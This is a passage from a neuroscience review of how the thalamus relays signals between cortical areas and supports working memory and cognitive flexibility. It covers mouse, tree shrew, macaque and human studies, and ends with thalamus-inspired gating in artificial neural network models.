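Neuroscientists know the transthalamic route best in mice, which feel textures with their whiskers. A signal from the whiskers goes through the brainstem to a first-order nucleus, the ventral posteromedial nucleus (VPm), and on to the primary touch area, S1. From S1, two routes lead to the secondary touch area, S2:

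- On the direct route, cells in S1 send their fibres straight to S2.
- On the transthalamic route, cells in layer 5 of S1 drive cells in a higher-order nucleus, the posterior medial nucleus (POm), and those cells drive neurons in S2.

Koster and Mo point out that the layer 5 cells that project to other cortical areas are largely separate from those that project to the thalamus. The transthalamic route is therefore unlikely to carry just a copy of the direct route's signal.

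The clearest evidence that the route works comes from a slice of mouse brain. In *The corticothalamocortical circuit drives higher-order cortex in the mouse* (2010), Brian Theyel, Daniel Llano and Murray Sherman cut the direct connection from S1 to S2 and then stimulated S1. S2 still became active, but the activity disappeared when they also cut through the thalamus. The experiment showed that the route through the thalamus can drive S2, but a brain slice can't show when an animal uses it.

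Signals also travel the other way, from S2 through POm to S1. Fibres from layer 5 of S2 drive POm, but in this direction the fibres from POm to the cortex act as modulators. Most cells in higher-order nuclei send branches to more than one cortical area, and electron microscopy of single POm cells has shown large, driver-like endings in one area and modulator-like endings in another. One thalamic cell may therefore relay signals to one area while adjusting the sensitivity of another.

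A thalamic input classed as a modulator can still have strong effects. Zhang and Bruno (2019), in *High-order thalamic inputs to primary somatosensory cortex are stronger and longer lasting*, used light to excite three sets of fibres that feed back to S1 in rats. Fibres from the motor cortex and S2 had fairly weak effects on cells in the upper layers. Fibres from POm excited the same cells more strongly, made them fire when combined with a touch to the whiskers, and could leave them excited for up to a second.

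Sherman and Guillery suggest a reason for cortical signals to pass through the thalamus, even though a direct fibre would be simpler. The layer 5 fibres also branch to motor centres, so POm receives a copy of the command sent to the brainstem to move the whiskers. POm can pass this copy to the next cortical area, which could then distinguish movement of the whiskers from movement of the texture they touch. Koster and Mo consider the recent recordings broadly favourable to this idea, but nobody has yet tested it directly with a suitable task and detailed tracking of movement.

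The detour also gives other parts of the brain a place to intervene, which a direct fibre from S1 to S2 lacks. Single POm cells can receive driving input from both S1 and the brainstem. If a cell fires only when the two inputs arrive together, it works like an AND gate, and if either is sufficient, it works like an OR gate. The zona incerta, a region below the thalamus, inhibits POm almost continuously. Layer 5 cells in the motor cortex can lift that inhibition by exciting some zona incerta cells, which suppress the neighbouring cells that inhibit POm. POm then briefly responds more readily to any input. The basal ganglia seem to hold back and release the motor part of the thalamus in a similar way.

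### What the two routes carry

Koster and Mo gathered the main experiments that recorded from or silenced parts of the transthalamic route in awake animals. In the visual system, researchers have mostly tried to determine which signals each route delivers.

Blot, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Visual intracortical and transthalamic pathways carry distinct information to cortical areas*, traced the inputs to pulvinar cells that project to AL, one of the mouse's higher visual areas. The layer 5 cells that contact these pulvinar cells were most numerous in V1, as a forward route from V1 to AL would require. Other inputs came from the superior colliculus and many areas of the cortex. Blot and colleagues then suppressed V1 by using light to excite its inhibitory neurons, while they imaged the endings of pulvinar fibres in AL. In the median session, this quietened about 62 per cent of the endings,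 and the average response to moving stripes fell by about 33 per cent. Suppressing AL itself quietened 39 per cent of the endings there and lowered the average response by about 22 per cent. The pulvinar evidently combines signals from V1 with signals from the area it projects to.

The combination affects what AL receives. Researchers had mice run through a virtual corridor and sometimes disconnected the moving scene from the treadmill. Direct fibres from V1 mostly carried signals about visual motion, while fibres from the pulvinar carried a mixture of signals about visual motion and the animal's own running.

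Neske and Cardin (2025), in *Higher-order thalamic input to cortex selectively conveys state information*, found a clearer difference between the direct and thalamic routes. Fibres reaching another higher visual area, PM, from lower cortical areas carried robust visual information, while those from the pulvinar carried information about how aroused the animal was. Neske and Cardin also silenced each set of fibres while mice passively watched moving stripes. Koster and Mo report that silencing the direct fibres reduced PM cells' response to contrast, while silencing the thalamic fibres reduced visual responses only moderately.

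This evidence suggests that the thalamic route to PM carries information about the animal's state more than it provides a second channel for visual information. This may conflict less with the findings of Blot and colleagues than it appears to, because AL and PM prefer different kinds of visual motion and may depend on the pulvinar to different degrees. Both teams also imaged fibre endings in layer 1, at the surface of the cortex, whereas higher-order sensory nuclei send most of their fibres to the middle layers of higher areas. Both sets of recordings could therefore underrepresent the endings that drive those areas. Neither experiment required the mice to make a visual decision.

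### Silencing the route during a task

The touch experiments did require decisions. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Posteromedial thalamic nucleus activity significantly contributes to perceptual discrimination*, trained mice to walk up to a window in the dark, feel two pieces of sandpaper with their whiskers, and poke their nose into a port on the side of the correct one. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct. The researchers used light to silence different fibres entering POm, or a drug to suppress POm itself:

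| What they silenced | Correct choices without silencing | Correct choices with silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem fibres to POm | 80.4% | 79.5% |
| Motor cortex fibres to POm | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| S1 fibres to POm | 84.9% | 72.6% |
| POm itself | 83.1% | 70.6% |
| S1 fibres and POm together | 83.9% | 69.5% |

Of the three inputs, only the fibres from S1 mattered, and silencing them impaired performance about as much as suppressing all of POm. Doing both was hardly worse than doing either alone, so POm's contribution to this task seems to depend mainly on S1. Silencing the S1 fibres raised the error rate by about 15 percentage points on the hardest comparisons, where the textures were most alike, and by 6 on the easiest.

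The mice lost about a third of their advantage over guessing, so a summary table in Koster and Mo overstates this result by listing texture discrimination as abolished. Suppressing VPm, the first-order nucleus, did reduce their performance to chance, which is unsurprising because VPm is the main route for whisker signals to the cortex.

Mo, McKinnon and Sherman (2024), in *A transthalamic pathway crucial for perception*, silenced the same fibres from S1 to POm at more precise moments. Nine mice with their heads held still learned to lick for a coarse texture and hold back for a smooth one, waiting about a second after each texture withdrew before responding. Silencing the fibres while the texture was touching the whiskers made the mice worse at telling every grade of texture from the smooth one. Their scores fell to around the level of mice with no whiskers, although only four animals were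 tested without whiskers. Silencing during the wait did less harm, mainly to the harder comparisons. The light used for silencing had no effect in mice without the light-sensitive protein, or when it was delivered elsewhere in the brain. The mice still moved their whiskers normally during silencing.

Some of these mice also had windows over S1 or S2, through which Mo and colleagues could observe cells' responses. Silencing the route did not change the total response to the textures. However, cells in S2 normally respond more to the rewarded texture, and silencing the route shifted their preference towards the unrewarded one. Effects in S1 were milder, as one would expect if POm drives S2 but only modulates S1. The S2 result is less secure than the change in behaviour because it rests on 158 cells in three mice, and only about 8 per cent of those cells responded reliably differently to the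 two textures in either condition. Even so, it suggests that the route supplies information about which texture matters, because signals that a texture was present clearly still reached S2 by other routes.

Simple detection seems to depend on the route less than discrimination does. Mo and colleagues trained four mice to report when a panel touching their whiskers moved, and silencing the route made them miss small movements but not large ones. In 2020, Naoya Takahashi's team had found a much more severe loss of detection, but they used a drug that suppressed the fibres throughout the task, including the moment of response, so part of the loss may have come from difficulty reporting the touch.

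A similar result holds for vision. McKinnon, Mo and Sherman (2025), in *Disruption of Transthalamic Circuitry from the Primary Visual Cortex Impairs Visual Discrimination*, silenced the fibres from layer 5 of V1 to the pulvinar while mice judged the angle of striped patterns. The mice became worse at discriminating across a range of angles, but only when the pattern appeared in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells served. This is a useful control, because distraction or drowsiness would have impaired discrimination across the whole visual field.

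Two of these three behavioural studies come from overlapping teams, and Sherman, who helped devise the theory of drivers and modulators, is an author of both. The third study, from Qi's group, therefore adds important support, since it agrees with the other two but was done in a different laboratory with freely moving mice.

### Do cortical areas talk only to each other?

There is now strong evidence that cortical areas communicate through the thalamus as well as through direct fibres. Transthalamic connections exist in several sensory and motor systems in mice, and they can drive a higher cortical area in a brain slice. Silencing the projection from cortex to thalamus impairs perception even though the direct fibres remain in place. These findings also weaken some of the older evidence for the direct route. Silencing all of S1 stops its signals to both POm and S2, so if an animal can then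 no longer tell textures apart, the experiment doesn't show which of the two signals it needed.

An animal may need both the direct route between cortical areas and the route through the thalamus, each for a different part of the job. Mo and colleagues chose their texture task partly because earlier work had shown that it depends on direct communication from S1 to S2. Koster and Mo cite other experiments in which the cells that project out of the cortex mattered more. In one, on a decision about sounds, silencing such cells in the parietal cortex impaired the choice, while silencing cells that project to other cortical areas did not. But the cells that project out of the cortex also supply the striatum, the superior colliculus and other structures, so the impairment cannot be attributed to the thalamus alone. Researchers have also rarely silenced the direct fibres selectively, so it is too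 early to rank the two routes.

The most serious gap is that no study in a behaving animal has yet isolated a whole transthalamic pathway. Each has interfered with only one of the pathway's connections. Silencing the fibres from S1 to POm can affect all of POm's targets, which include the motor cortex, the striatum and S1 as well as S2. A mouse might therefore fail the task because S2 lacks its usual input, or because the striatum does. Silencing the fibres from POm to S2 would also block signals from some POm cells that get their main input from outside S1. Mo and colleagues monitored S2 during their experiment, which narrows the possible explanations but does not rule out indirect effects.

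The experiments also provide little evidence about what the thalamus does to a message on the way. Because relay cells hardly excite one another, Qi and colleagues suspect that POm combines the input from S1 with information from other sources and sends the result on, rather than processing the S1 input on its own. Gating of this kind would explain the present results without relay cells having to perform an operation as elaborate as a rotation. There is less evidence outside touch and vision. No behavioural experiment has tested the auditory version of the route. In the frontal lobes, where silencing affects working memory and rule switching, most of the pathways studied so far appear to be loops between the thalamus and one cortical area.

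To close the main gap, researchers need a way to control only the thalamic cells that receive layer 5 input from one chosen area and project to another. The viruses biologists use to label cells one synapse downstream cannot yet isolate these cells, because layer 6 projects to the same nuclei and the viruses travel along its fibres too. Koster and Mo hope that newer tracers, combined with genetic methods for targeting cell types, will separate the layer 5 pathway from the layer 6 one.

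## Do working memory and flexible thinking depend on the thalamus?

The touch and vision experiments mostly tested how animals judge something in front of them. Thinking also requires working memory (keeping information in mind for seconds after it disappears) and flexibility (switching from one rule to another). Neuroscientists have long associated both with the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. According to *Variation of connectivity across exemplar sensory and associative thalamocortical loops*, the prefrontal cortex gets its largest thalamic input from the mediodorsal nucleus (MD). MD, a higher-order nucleus, also receives signals from the prefrontal cortex, so the two form a loop.

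A loop between the thalamus and cortex could help explain working memory, because activity in a single neuron fades within about ten milliseconds. *Maintenance of persistent activity in a frontal thalamocortical loop* (Guo, Inagaki and colleagues, 2017) argues that activity lasting for seconds must come from neurons that keep exciting one another. Many models put all of those neurons in one patch of cortex, but in 2017 three teams reported that the thalamus takes part too. Xiao-Jing Wang, a neuroscientist at New York University who was not involved in the work, called the thalamus "an essential partner with the cortex" (Simons Foundation, 2017).

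### Keeping a rule or a place in mind

In *Thalamic amplification of cortical connectivity sustains attentional control* (2017), one of the three studies, Schmitt, Wimmer and colleagues trained mice to follow either a light or a sound. At the start of each trial, a tenth of a second of filtered noise signalled which one to follow. After a delay of about 0.4 seconds, the light and the sound came on together and pointed to opposite sides, so the mouse had to remember the rule to find its reward.

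Some prefrontal cells each fired briefly at one moment in the delay, usually under only one of the two rules, and together they formed a sequence that covered the whole delay. When the researchers used light to silence MD during the delay, the mice could no longer choose properly. A harder version of the task with four response ports showed that they were following the wrong sense. Silencing the lateral geniculate nucleus instead made mice misjudge where the target was. Silencing MD left the start of the prefrontal sequence largely intact but weakened the rest, which suggests that MD helps to maintain the rule but is not needed to register it.

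Many MD cells also fired at particular moments in the delay, but nearly all fired the same way under both rules. A decoder, a program for inferring the rule from the cells' firing, succeeded with prefrontal cells but failed with 156 MD cells. Schmitt and colleagues concluded that MD strengthens the connections among prefrontal cells that already represent the rule. When they made MD more excitable, the prefrontal excitatory cells influenced one another more without firing more, and the mice's lapses fell by 26 per cent.

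Bolkan, Stujenske and colleagues (2017), in *Thalamic projections sustain prefrontal activity during working memory maintenance*, gave mice a simpler thing to remember. A mouse visited one arm of a T-shaped maze, waited, and then had to choose the other arm. Silencing the fibres from MD to the medial prefrontal cortex made the mice perform worse after a 60-second wait, but not after a 10-second one. Koster and Mo add that silencing impaired the mice only when it happened during the wait, and that silencing MD's fibres to the orbitofrontal cortex, a neighbouring frontal area, did not impair them. Bolkan and colleagues linked the fibres running the other way, from the prefrontal cortex to MD, to the choice after the wait.

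Some prefrontal cells fired more during the delay on correct trials but not on incorrect ones, and they needed MD to keep firing. Few of these cells responded to particular places in the maze. The place-sensitive cells depended on input from the hippocampus, not on MD. So in this task, information about where the mouse had been seems to have reached the prefrontal cortex from the hippocampus, while MD kept other prefrontal cells active.

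The mice in the light-and-sound task needed MD for a delay of less than half a second, but the mice in the maze managed a ten-second delay without MD's input to the medial prefrontal cortex. The length of the delay therefore can't be the only thing that determines when MD matters. The mice also had different things to remember, and Schmitt and colleagues silenced MD itself, while Bolkan and colleagues silenced only one set of its fibres.

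### Preparing a movement

Guo and colleagues studied a different loop between a frontal motor area called ALM and the thalamic nuclei that exchange signals with it, mainly the ventral medial and ventral anterior-lateral nuclei. Their mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.2 or 1.3 seconds, then licked left or right to report where it had been. During the wait, many ALM cells fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to lick.

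Strong silencing of the thalamus cut ALM's activity to 6 per cent of normal within about a tenth of a second. Of 314 ALM cells, 309 fired less. ALM's activity began to fall about five milliseconds after the thalamus's did, too soon for the effect to have travelled through the primary motor cortex. Silencing other cortical areas had far less effect on ALM, including the primary motor cortex and the ALM on the other side of the brain, which is anatomically its largest source of input.

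The thalamic nuclei also depended on ALM, since silencing ALM cut their activity to 25 per cent. Unlike the MD cells in the light-and-sound task, these thalamic cells carried the relevant information. About 69 per cent distinguished left trials from right ones, almost the same share as in ALM.

Guo and colleagues concluded that the cortex cannot sustain this activity on its own. Their result is strong evidence that a theory of how mice prepare a movement should include the thalamus. It is weaker evidence about MD, because the silencing centred on other nuclei, though it may have reached part of MD.

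### Noticing that the situation has changed

To behave flexibly, an animal must often notice an unannounced change. In *Thalamic regulation of switching between cortical representations enables cognitive flexibility*, Rikhye, Gilra and Halassa (2019) again had mice choose between a visual and an auditory target. Sounds indicated the rule in some blocks of trials, and visual cues did in others. The mice did equally well with both types of cue. An earlier conference abstract, *Mediodorsal thalamus permits cognitive flexibility by suppressing conflicting prefrontal representations* (Rikhye, Wimmer and Halassa, 2018), reported that errors rose after each unannounced change and that the mice took about ten trials to readjust.

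Prefrontal cells represented the cues and the choices. According to the review *The thalamus in psychosis spectrum disorder*, MD cells instead represented the "cueing context", which is the set of cues that had been in use over many trials. Some MD cells also suppressed prefrontal activity, which let the prefrontal cortex switch from representing the old context to representing the new one. MD would thus strengthen a prefrontal pattern while it is useful and suppress it when it no longer applies.

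Mukherjee, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Thalamic circuits for independent control of prefrontal signal and noise*, found two types of thalamic cell with different effects on the prefrontal cortex. One type carries the D2 dopamine receptor and mainly contacts prefrontal neurons that inhibit other inhibitory neurons. This releases excitatory cells from inhibition, which amplifies weak signals. The other type carries the GRIK4 receptor and mainly contacts neurons that inhibit the excitatory cells directly, so it dampens prefrontal activity.

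To see when each type matters, the researchers replaced the single cue with 16 short pulses of noise. Some pulses favoured the light, some favoured the sound, and some were blank. The mouse had to follow whichever had more pulses. A cue could be hard to interpret because the pulses conflicted, say eight against six, or because nearly all of them were blank. Silencing the prefrontal cortex harmed performance at every level of conflict, while silencing MD did more harm the more the pulses conflicted. Silencing one type of MD cell at a time gave a more surprising result:

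| Cells silenced | Pulses conflict strongly | Few pulses carry information |
|---|---|---|
| D2 cells, which amplify | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
| GRIK4 cells, which dampen | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose |

Amplifying a conflicting cue also amplifies the misleading pulses, and dampening a sparse cue weakens already limited evidence. General damage or distraction can't easily explain the results, because the same manipulation helped in one condition and hurt in the other. The link between each cell type and its natural activity is less certain, since it is based on 17 identified GRIK4 cells and 20 D2 cells.

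This flexibility depends on particular nuclei. *Do the rat anterior thalamic nuclei contribute to behavioural flexibility?* reports that rats with damage to the anterior nuclei, which lie close to MD, had little trouble switching from one kind of cue to another. Earlier studies had found much more severe effects after damage to MD or the prefrontal cortex. Signal direction also matters. Koster and Mo describe a 2018 experiment by Alcaraz and colleagues in which rats learned that two different actions earned two different rewards. Silencing the fibres in either direction between MD and the prefrontal cortex left learning intact but stopped the rats from adapting properly when one reward lost its value. Only silencing the fibres from MD to the prefrontal cortex also stopped them from adapting when an action no longer reliably produced its reward.

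### Two routes compared in tree shrews

An animal that follows a faint cue and gets no reward may have misread the cue, or the rule linking cues to rewards may have changed. It should look more carefully next time if it misread the cue, and switch rules if the rule changed. *Prefrontal transthalamic uncertainty processing drives flexible switching* (Lam et al., 2025) studied this problem in tree shrews, small mammals more closely related to primates than mice are. The animals used cues of varying clarity to work out what to do, and the rule reversed from time to time.

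Single cells in the frontal cortex responded to mixtures of the task's features and uncertainties, so it was unclear how the brain could attribute an error to the right cause. MD represented uncertainty about the cue separately from uncertainty about the rule. Newswise's research alert on the paper calls this "demixing" and describes the thalamus as a low-dimensional route between cortical areas. MD might pass on a few summary quantities, such as how doubtful the current rule is, rather than the detailed pattern of cortical activity.

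Lam and colleagues then compared two routes out of the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area that monitors errors. According to Koster and Mo's summary, silencing its fibres to MD delayed the animals' switch to the new rule, but silencing its direct fibres to the prefrontal cortex had no effect. If cortical areas communicated only through direct connections, we would expect the opposite result.

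The lack of an effect from the direct fibres is weaker evidence than the effect from the thalamic route, because the light may have missed some of the direct fibres or other cortical areas may have compensated for their loss. The animals still switched rules eventually, so the thalamic route speeds up switching but isn't the only way to do it. The direct fibres may well matter for something other than switching rules.

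There is also some doubt about what the thalamic route carries. Koster and Mo point out that the method silences fibres from both layer 5 and layer 6, so it affects modulators as well as drivers. In mice, Schmitt and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex drives MD but MD only modulates the prefrontal cortex. If the same is true of tree shrews, the signal from the cingulate cortex might change how prefrontal cells respond to one another without conveying information of its own.

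*Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* reports that ultrasound aimed at the anterior and dorsomedial thalamus changed how much macaques relied on their estimates that a reversal had happened when deciding whether to switch. Ultrasound aimed at either of two other targets also changed this reliance, so the thalamus seems to be one part of a larger switching circuit.

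### Brain scans of people

Researchers can rarely silence part of a healthy person's thalamus, so most human evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. In *Thalamocortical contributions to cognitive task activity*, Hwang, Shine and colleagues (2022) combined scans of 21 people doing 25 tasks with scans of 6 people doing 103. The 127 different tasks included tests of language, memory, emotion and movement.

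The researchers tried to predict the pattern of cortical activity during each task from activity in the thalamus alone. They measured how strongly each small volume of the thalamus responded to the task, multiplied that by how closely its activity usually rose and fell with each cortical region's, and added up the results. The predicted patterns correlated with the real ones at 0.29 in the larger group and 0.15 in the smaller. Correcting for noise in the scans raised these figures to 0.50 and 0.62, so the thalamus accounted for up to 38 per cent of the variation. Predictions made in the same way from the hippocampus, from three parts of the basal ganglia, and from each of 100 cortical regions about the size of the thalamus were less accurate.

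In the group of six, the model did not reliably beat a version that used the same average thalamic pattern for every task, which weakens the result. Much of the model's success in that group may have come from activity common to all the tasks. The model did beat that version in the larger group.

In *The thalamus encodes and updates context representations during hierarchical cognitive control*, Chen, Leach and colleagues (2024) examined what the thalamus represents. Their 59 volunteers saw a cue and then a picture. The cue was either solid or hollow, and this context determined whether its shape or its colour mattered. The relevant feature then determined which of two questions they answered about the picture, whether it showed a face or whether it showed a scene. They took 0.99 seconds on average to respond when nothing changed, 1.07 when the relevant feature changed within the same context,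 and 1.16 when the context changed.

MD and several other nuclei responded more strongly when the context changed, but not reliably more strongly when only the feature changed. A decoder could also identify the context from thalamic activity. This effect was consistent across people but very small, with accuracy of about 52 per cent where guessing would give 50. The decoder could not reliably identify the cue's colour or shape, or the judgement the person had to make. The two contexts looked different, so the decoder's accuracy may partly reflect the cue's appearance, although its failure with colour and shape makes that less likely.

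Other scans suggest that the human thalamus, like MD in mice, matters most when people are unsure what to do. In *Thalamocortical excitability modulation guides human perception under uncertainty* (Kosciessa, Lindenberger and Garrett, 2021), young adults watched moving patterns without always knowing which of four features they would have to report. Activity in the frontal cortex and thalamus rose with the number of features they might be asked about. *Broadscale dampening of uncertainty adjustment in the aging brain* (Kosciessa, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 younger adults with 53 older ones and found that the older adults' brains generally adjusted less to uncertainty.

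Practice may also reduce the thalamus's involvement. Jarrett, Zwosta and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Changes Between Thalamic Nuclei and Cortical Networks Across Stimulus–Response Learning*, scanned 52 people as their responses to pictures became automatic. Activity in higher-order nuclei became less correlated with activity in the frontoparietal network, a set of cortical areas for deliberate control. The results for MD were harder to interpret because its correlation with another cortical network fell on the right and rose on the left.

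None of these scans can show that the thalamus causes the cortical activity it predicts. A correlation doesn't show which region influences the other, and every part of the cortex sends signals to the thalamus. The thalamus would still predict cortical activity well if it only received those signals, or if it and the cortex shared a source of input. Functional MRI is also too slow to show the order of events, because blood oxygen changes over seconds, while ALM fell silent within milliseconds of the thalamus falling silent.

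Decoding is similarly limited because it can show that a region's activity contains information, but not where the information came from or whether the brain uses it. For example, Schmitt and colleagues found a few MD cells that seemed to prefer one rule. When they made MD more excitable, such cells began to respond under the other rule as well, yet the mice performed better. A decoder could have read the rule from those cells, but the mice evidently did not need those cells to tell the rules apart.

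### Does the thalamus hold the thought or support it?

The experiments allow two readings. The thalamus might represent the content of a thought, such as "follow the sound" or "lick left", or it might sustain and switch representations held in the cortex. The best evidence for the first reading comes from the motor loop, where most thalamic cells fired differently for left and right. Recordings from macaques also support it. *Intralaminar and medial thalamic influence on cortical synchrony, information transmission and cognition* notes that about half the cells in one division of MD fired more while monkeys remembered something. The share of cells there that were tuned to a particular direction was similar to that in the prefrontal cortex.

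Thalamic cells could have inherited that content from the cortex. In macaques, deactivating part of the prefrontal cortex reduced MD's activity during the delay. When Guo and colleagues silenced ALM in mice, the thalamic cells that kept firing were ones that had already been less selective, which suggests that the selective cells depended on ALM. But ALM's selectivity also depended on the thalamus. After only weak silencing of the thalamus, the firing of ALM cells differed less between left and right trials, even in some cells whose average firing hadn't changed. In the motor loop, then, the thalamus and ALM seem to maintain the plan jointly.

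The sustaining-and-switching interpretation better fits the evidence on MD in mice. MD cells did not encode the rule in the light-and-sound task and carried little information about the choice in the 16-pulse task, yet silencing them impaired performance on both. The maze experiment supports this interpretation, because most of the prefrontal cells that depended on MD did not respond to places. Its independent support is important because the studies by Schmitt, Rikhye and Mukherjee and their colleagues all share an author, Michael Halassa.

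Still, MD does represent some facts about the world, namely which cues currently apply and how reliable they are. The weak decoding of context in people is consistent with this. At least in mice, however, MD doesn't seem to represent the particular rule or choice that the animal has in mind. The macaque recordings suggest that the division of labour between MD and the cortex may be less strict in primates. Researchers could test this by silencing only the thalamic cells that prefer one remembered direction. If those cells hold the content, the animal should err towards the other direction, but if they only support the cortex, memory for both directions should suffer.

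The thalamus seems to do more than supply uniform excitation, so a cortex-only computer model probably couldn't replace it with a constant. Weak silencing of the thalamus made some ALM cells fire more, which the loss of uniform excitation would not do. Making the whole prefrontal cortex more excitable worsened the mice's performance in the light-and-sound task, while making MD more excitable improved it. The 16-pulse task required amplification on some trials and dampening on others, so a replacement for MD would have to track how reliable the current evidence is. MD does much of this tracking in these animals, though an additional area of cortex might be able to do it.

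## What can a thalamus-like part add to an artificial neural network?

The experiments on mice suggest that the thalamus can keep cortical activity going and change how strongly cortical cells affect one another. Modellers can give an artificial network both abilities by adding a few units that switch on and off. It is less clear whether these units work better than the gates engineers already use.

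### A loop with a switch

Modellers often treat a patch of cortex as a recurrent network, in which neurons send signals to one another as well as onwards. If *x* lists the activity of every neuron and *J* lists the strength of every connection between them, a standard equation is

*τ* d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *Jx*

The term −*x* makes activity fade, and *τ* sets how fast, about 10 milliseconds for a single neuron. The term *Jx* adds what the neurons receive from one another. A thalamic unit reads a weighted sum of the cortical activity, using weights *v*, and sends the result back to the cortex with weights *u*. If it responds almost instantly, the cortex behaves as if its own connections had changed from *J* to

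*J* + *g u v*ᵀ

Here *g* is the gate, which is 1 when open and 0 when closed. Opening it changes how the whole network behaves without changing any connection inside the cortex.

The simplest case has one cortical neuron with no connection to itself, so *J* = 0, and a loop gain (*u* times *v*) of 0.9. With the gate closed, *τ* d*x*/d*t* = −*x*. With the gate open, *τ* d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 0.9*x* = −0.1*x*, so activity fades ten times more slowly. After 50 milliseconds, 61 per cent of the activity remains if the gate is open, and less than 1 per cent if it is closed. The network can therefore hold a brief response as a short memory by opening the gate, then clear it by closing the gate.

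| Loop gain | Time for activity to fall to 37% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 milliseconds |
| 0.5 | 20 milliseconds |
| 0.9 | 100 milliseconds |
| 0.99 | 1 second |
| 1 | Never falls |

Longer memories need a more precise gain. For activity to last through the 60-second wait in the maze experiment, the gain would have to be about 0.9998, and any gain above 1 makes activity grow without limit. *Remembrance of things perceived*, which argues for adding thalamic gates to artificial networks, warns that recurrent circuits can amplify a brief signal into something like an epileptic seizure.

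Activity in a network of many neurons is a mixture of patterns, each described by a number called an eigenvalue, *λ*. A pattern fades over a time *τ*/(1 − Re *λ*) and, if it oscillates, repeats every 2π*τ*/Im *λ*, where Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts. The one-neuron loop has *λ* = 0.9. A larger loop can shift many eigenvalues at once, so it can change both how long the activity lasts and its rhythm.

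This mathematics doesn't require a thalamus, because an extra cortical neuron with the same connections and its own switch would have the same effect. The case for the thalamus comes from anatomy. Thalamic relay cells hardly excite one another, so separate loops can stay separate. The basal ganglia also already inhibit these cells, and that inhibition could serve as the switch.

### Sequences of movements

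A dancer who knows ten moves can perform them in any order, although there are 90 possible changes from one move to another. *Thalamic control of cortical dynamics in a model of flexible motor sequencing* (Logiaco, Abbott and Escola, 2021) uses gated loops to explain how a brain could do this without practising every change. In the model, the basal ganglia silence the thalamic units for every learned move except the current one. Learning alters only the connections to and from the thalamic units, and each move has its own units, so learning a new move cannot damage the old ones.

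The simulated cortex had 500 neurons and up to 250,000 internal connections. Each thalamic unit had only 1,000 connections, 500 from the cortex and 500 back to it. Logiaco and colleagues derived a formula that sets the weights *v* so that the combined circuit contains the activity patterns a movement needs. Twenty patterns were enough for their main test, an output with one large peak and smaller ripples on either side. The method becomes unreliable if a movement needs too many patterns, or patterns too different from those the cortex already produces.

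A move also has to start from the right cortical activity. When the modellers chose the weights *u* at random, errors of 1 per cent in the starting activity could ruin the move. Adjusting *u* largely fixed this. To set the starting activity, they added a preparatory loop of 50 thalamic units, which quickly clears what the last move left behind while another input specifies the next one. The same loop serves all 90 changes. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* uses control theory to reach a similar design, in which a loop through the thalamus is on while an animal prepares a movement and switches off when it begins.

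*Thalamocortical motor circuit insights for more robust hierarchical control of complex sequences* (2020) compared this kind of thalamocortical model with recurrent networks trained in standard ways, which did not learn robust and flexible sequencing. The thalamocortical model's errors were not significantly larger when it performed moves in sequence than when it started each move from random activity.

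These models showed that the circuit could work if someone calculated the right weights. In *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks*, Kumar, Mattar and Duncker (2026) built a version that learns the weights. Their system, CABRA, controls a simulated six-muscle arm. A shared recurrent network represents the cortex, and ten small networks called adapters represent the thalamic loops. A selector, representing the basal ganglia, uses a demonstration to pick one adapter for the outward movement and another for the return. Each adapter adds its own learned change to the shared network's activity.

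CABRA learned straight reaches, circles in both directions and two kinds of figure-eight. The researchers let the adapters change the shared network in any way, but each ended up changing it along only five or six dimensions, while the network's own activity covered about 30. This supports Logiaco and colleagues' idea that a small loop can redirect a large network.

The harder test joined a straight outward movement to a curved return, and then a curved outward movement to a straight return, which were new combinations. The researchers froze CABRA and a comparison network that received a signal naming the movement to make. They then trained only the mixture of adapters (for CABRA) or signals (for the comparison network) to use at each moment. The comparison network's error was about seven times CABRA's. When each system could use only one adapter or signal at a time, the ratio fell to about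 2.5, so blending adapters accounted for much of CABRA's advantage.

The comparison does not isolate the value of the loops, because the other network was a plain recurrent one, while CABRA had a more capable core and about 1.3 million weights in its adapters. Kumar and colleagues also report that CABRA could not learn effectively without its adapters, but the choice of adapter was its main source of information about which movement to make.

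### Working out which context applies

In another group of models, the thalamus protects old learning. Training a network on a new task usually changes the weights that an old task depended on, so the network gets worse at the old task, a problem called catastrophic interference. *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* argues that the usual engineering remedies are hard to imagine in a brain. Protecting important weights requires calculating how important each one is, and adding a subnetwork for every task requires ever more neurons. The review proposes that the thalamus amplifies the cortical connections that suit the current task.

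Suppose a network has learned to sort cards by colour and by shape, and its answers suddenly become wrong. It could change its weights, or it could treat the errors as a sign that the rule has switched. Hummos's 2023 algorithm, *Thalamus*, takes the second approach. It gives the network a short list of numbers that represents the context and influences how the network responds. After an error, the algorithm adjusts those numbers instead of the weights, so the network can return to a rule it has already learned. The algorithm was inspired by evidence that the cortex sends error signals to the thalamus, but it adjusts the numbers by gradient descent, the usual method of training networks.

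*Rapid context inference in a thalamocortical model using recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes a more biological mechanism. Model prefrontal cells send signals to model MD cells, and connections strengthen when the cells they link are active together. The MD cells compete, and the winners represent one context and silence prefrontal cells irrelevant to it. Silent cells take little part in learning, which protects what they learned earlier. The model recognised a context within a few trials. When it learned a series of cognitive tasks, the MD-like part reduced forgetting and helped the model learn later contexts.

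*Thalamic regulation of frontal interactions in human cognitive flexibility* presents an earlier model that also includes competition. It models a task in which volunteers felt a cue that meant "up" or "down" and predicted whether the next stimulus would match it. About every 50 trials, the probability of a match switched without warning between values such as 90, 70 and 50 per cent. The model solved the task, and its behaviour changed over the trials much as people's did.

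*Mediodorsal thalamus regulates task uncertainty to enable cognitive flexibility* (Zhang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model from some of the researchers who ran the 16-pulse experiment in mice. The model adds an MD part to a recurrent prefrontal network. The MD part improved the network's working memory, helped it cope with unclear cues and let it switch contexts quickly. When given the kinds of connections found in mice, the model also reproduced important features of the recordings. That makes it a plausible explanation of the mouse data, though modellers who already know the data can choose a design that fits them. Correctly predicting the result of an experiment that nobody had done would be stronger evidence for the model.

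### Predictions and shared maps in vision

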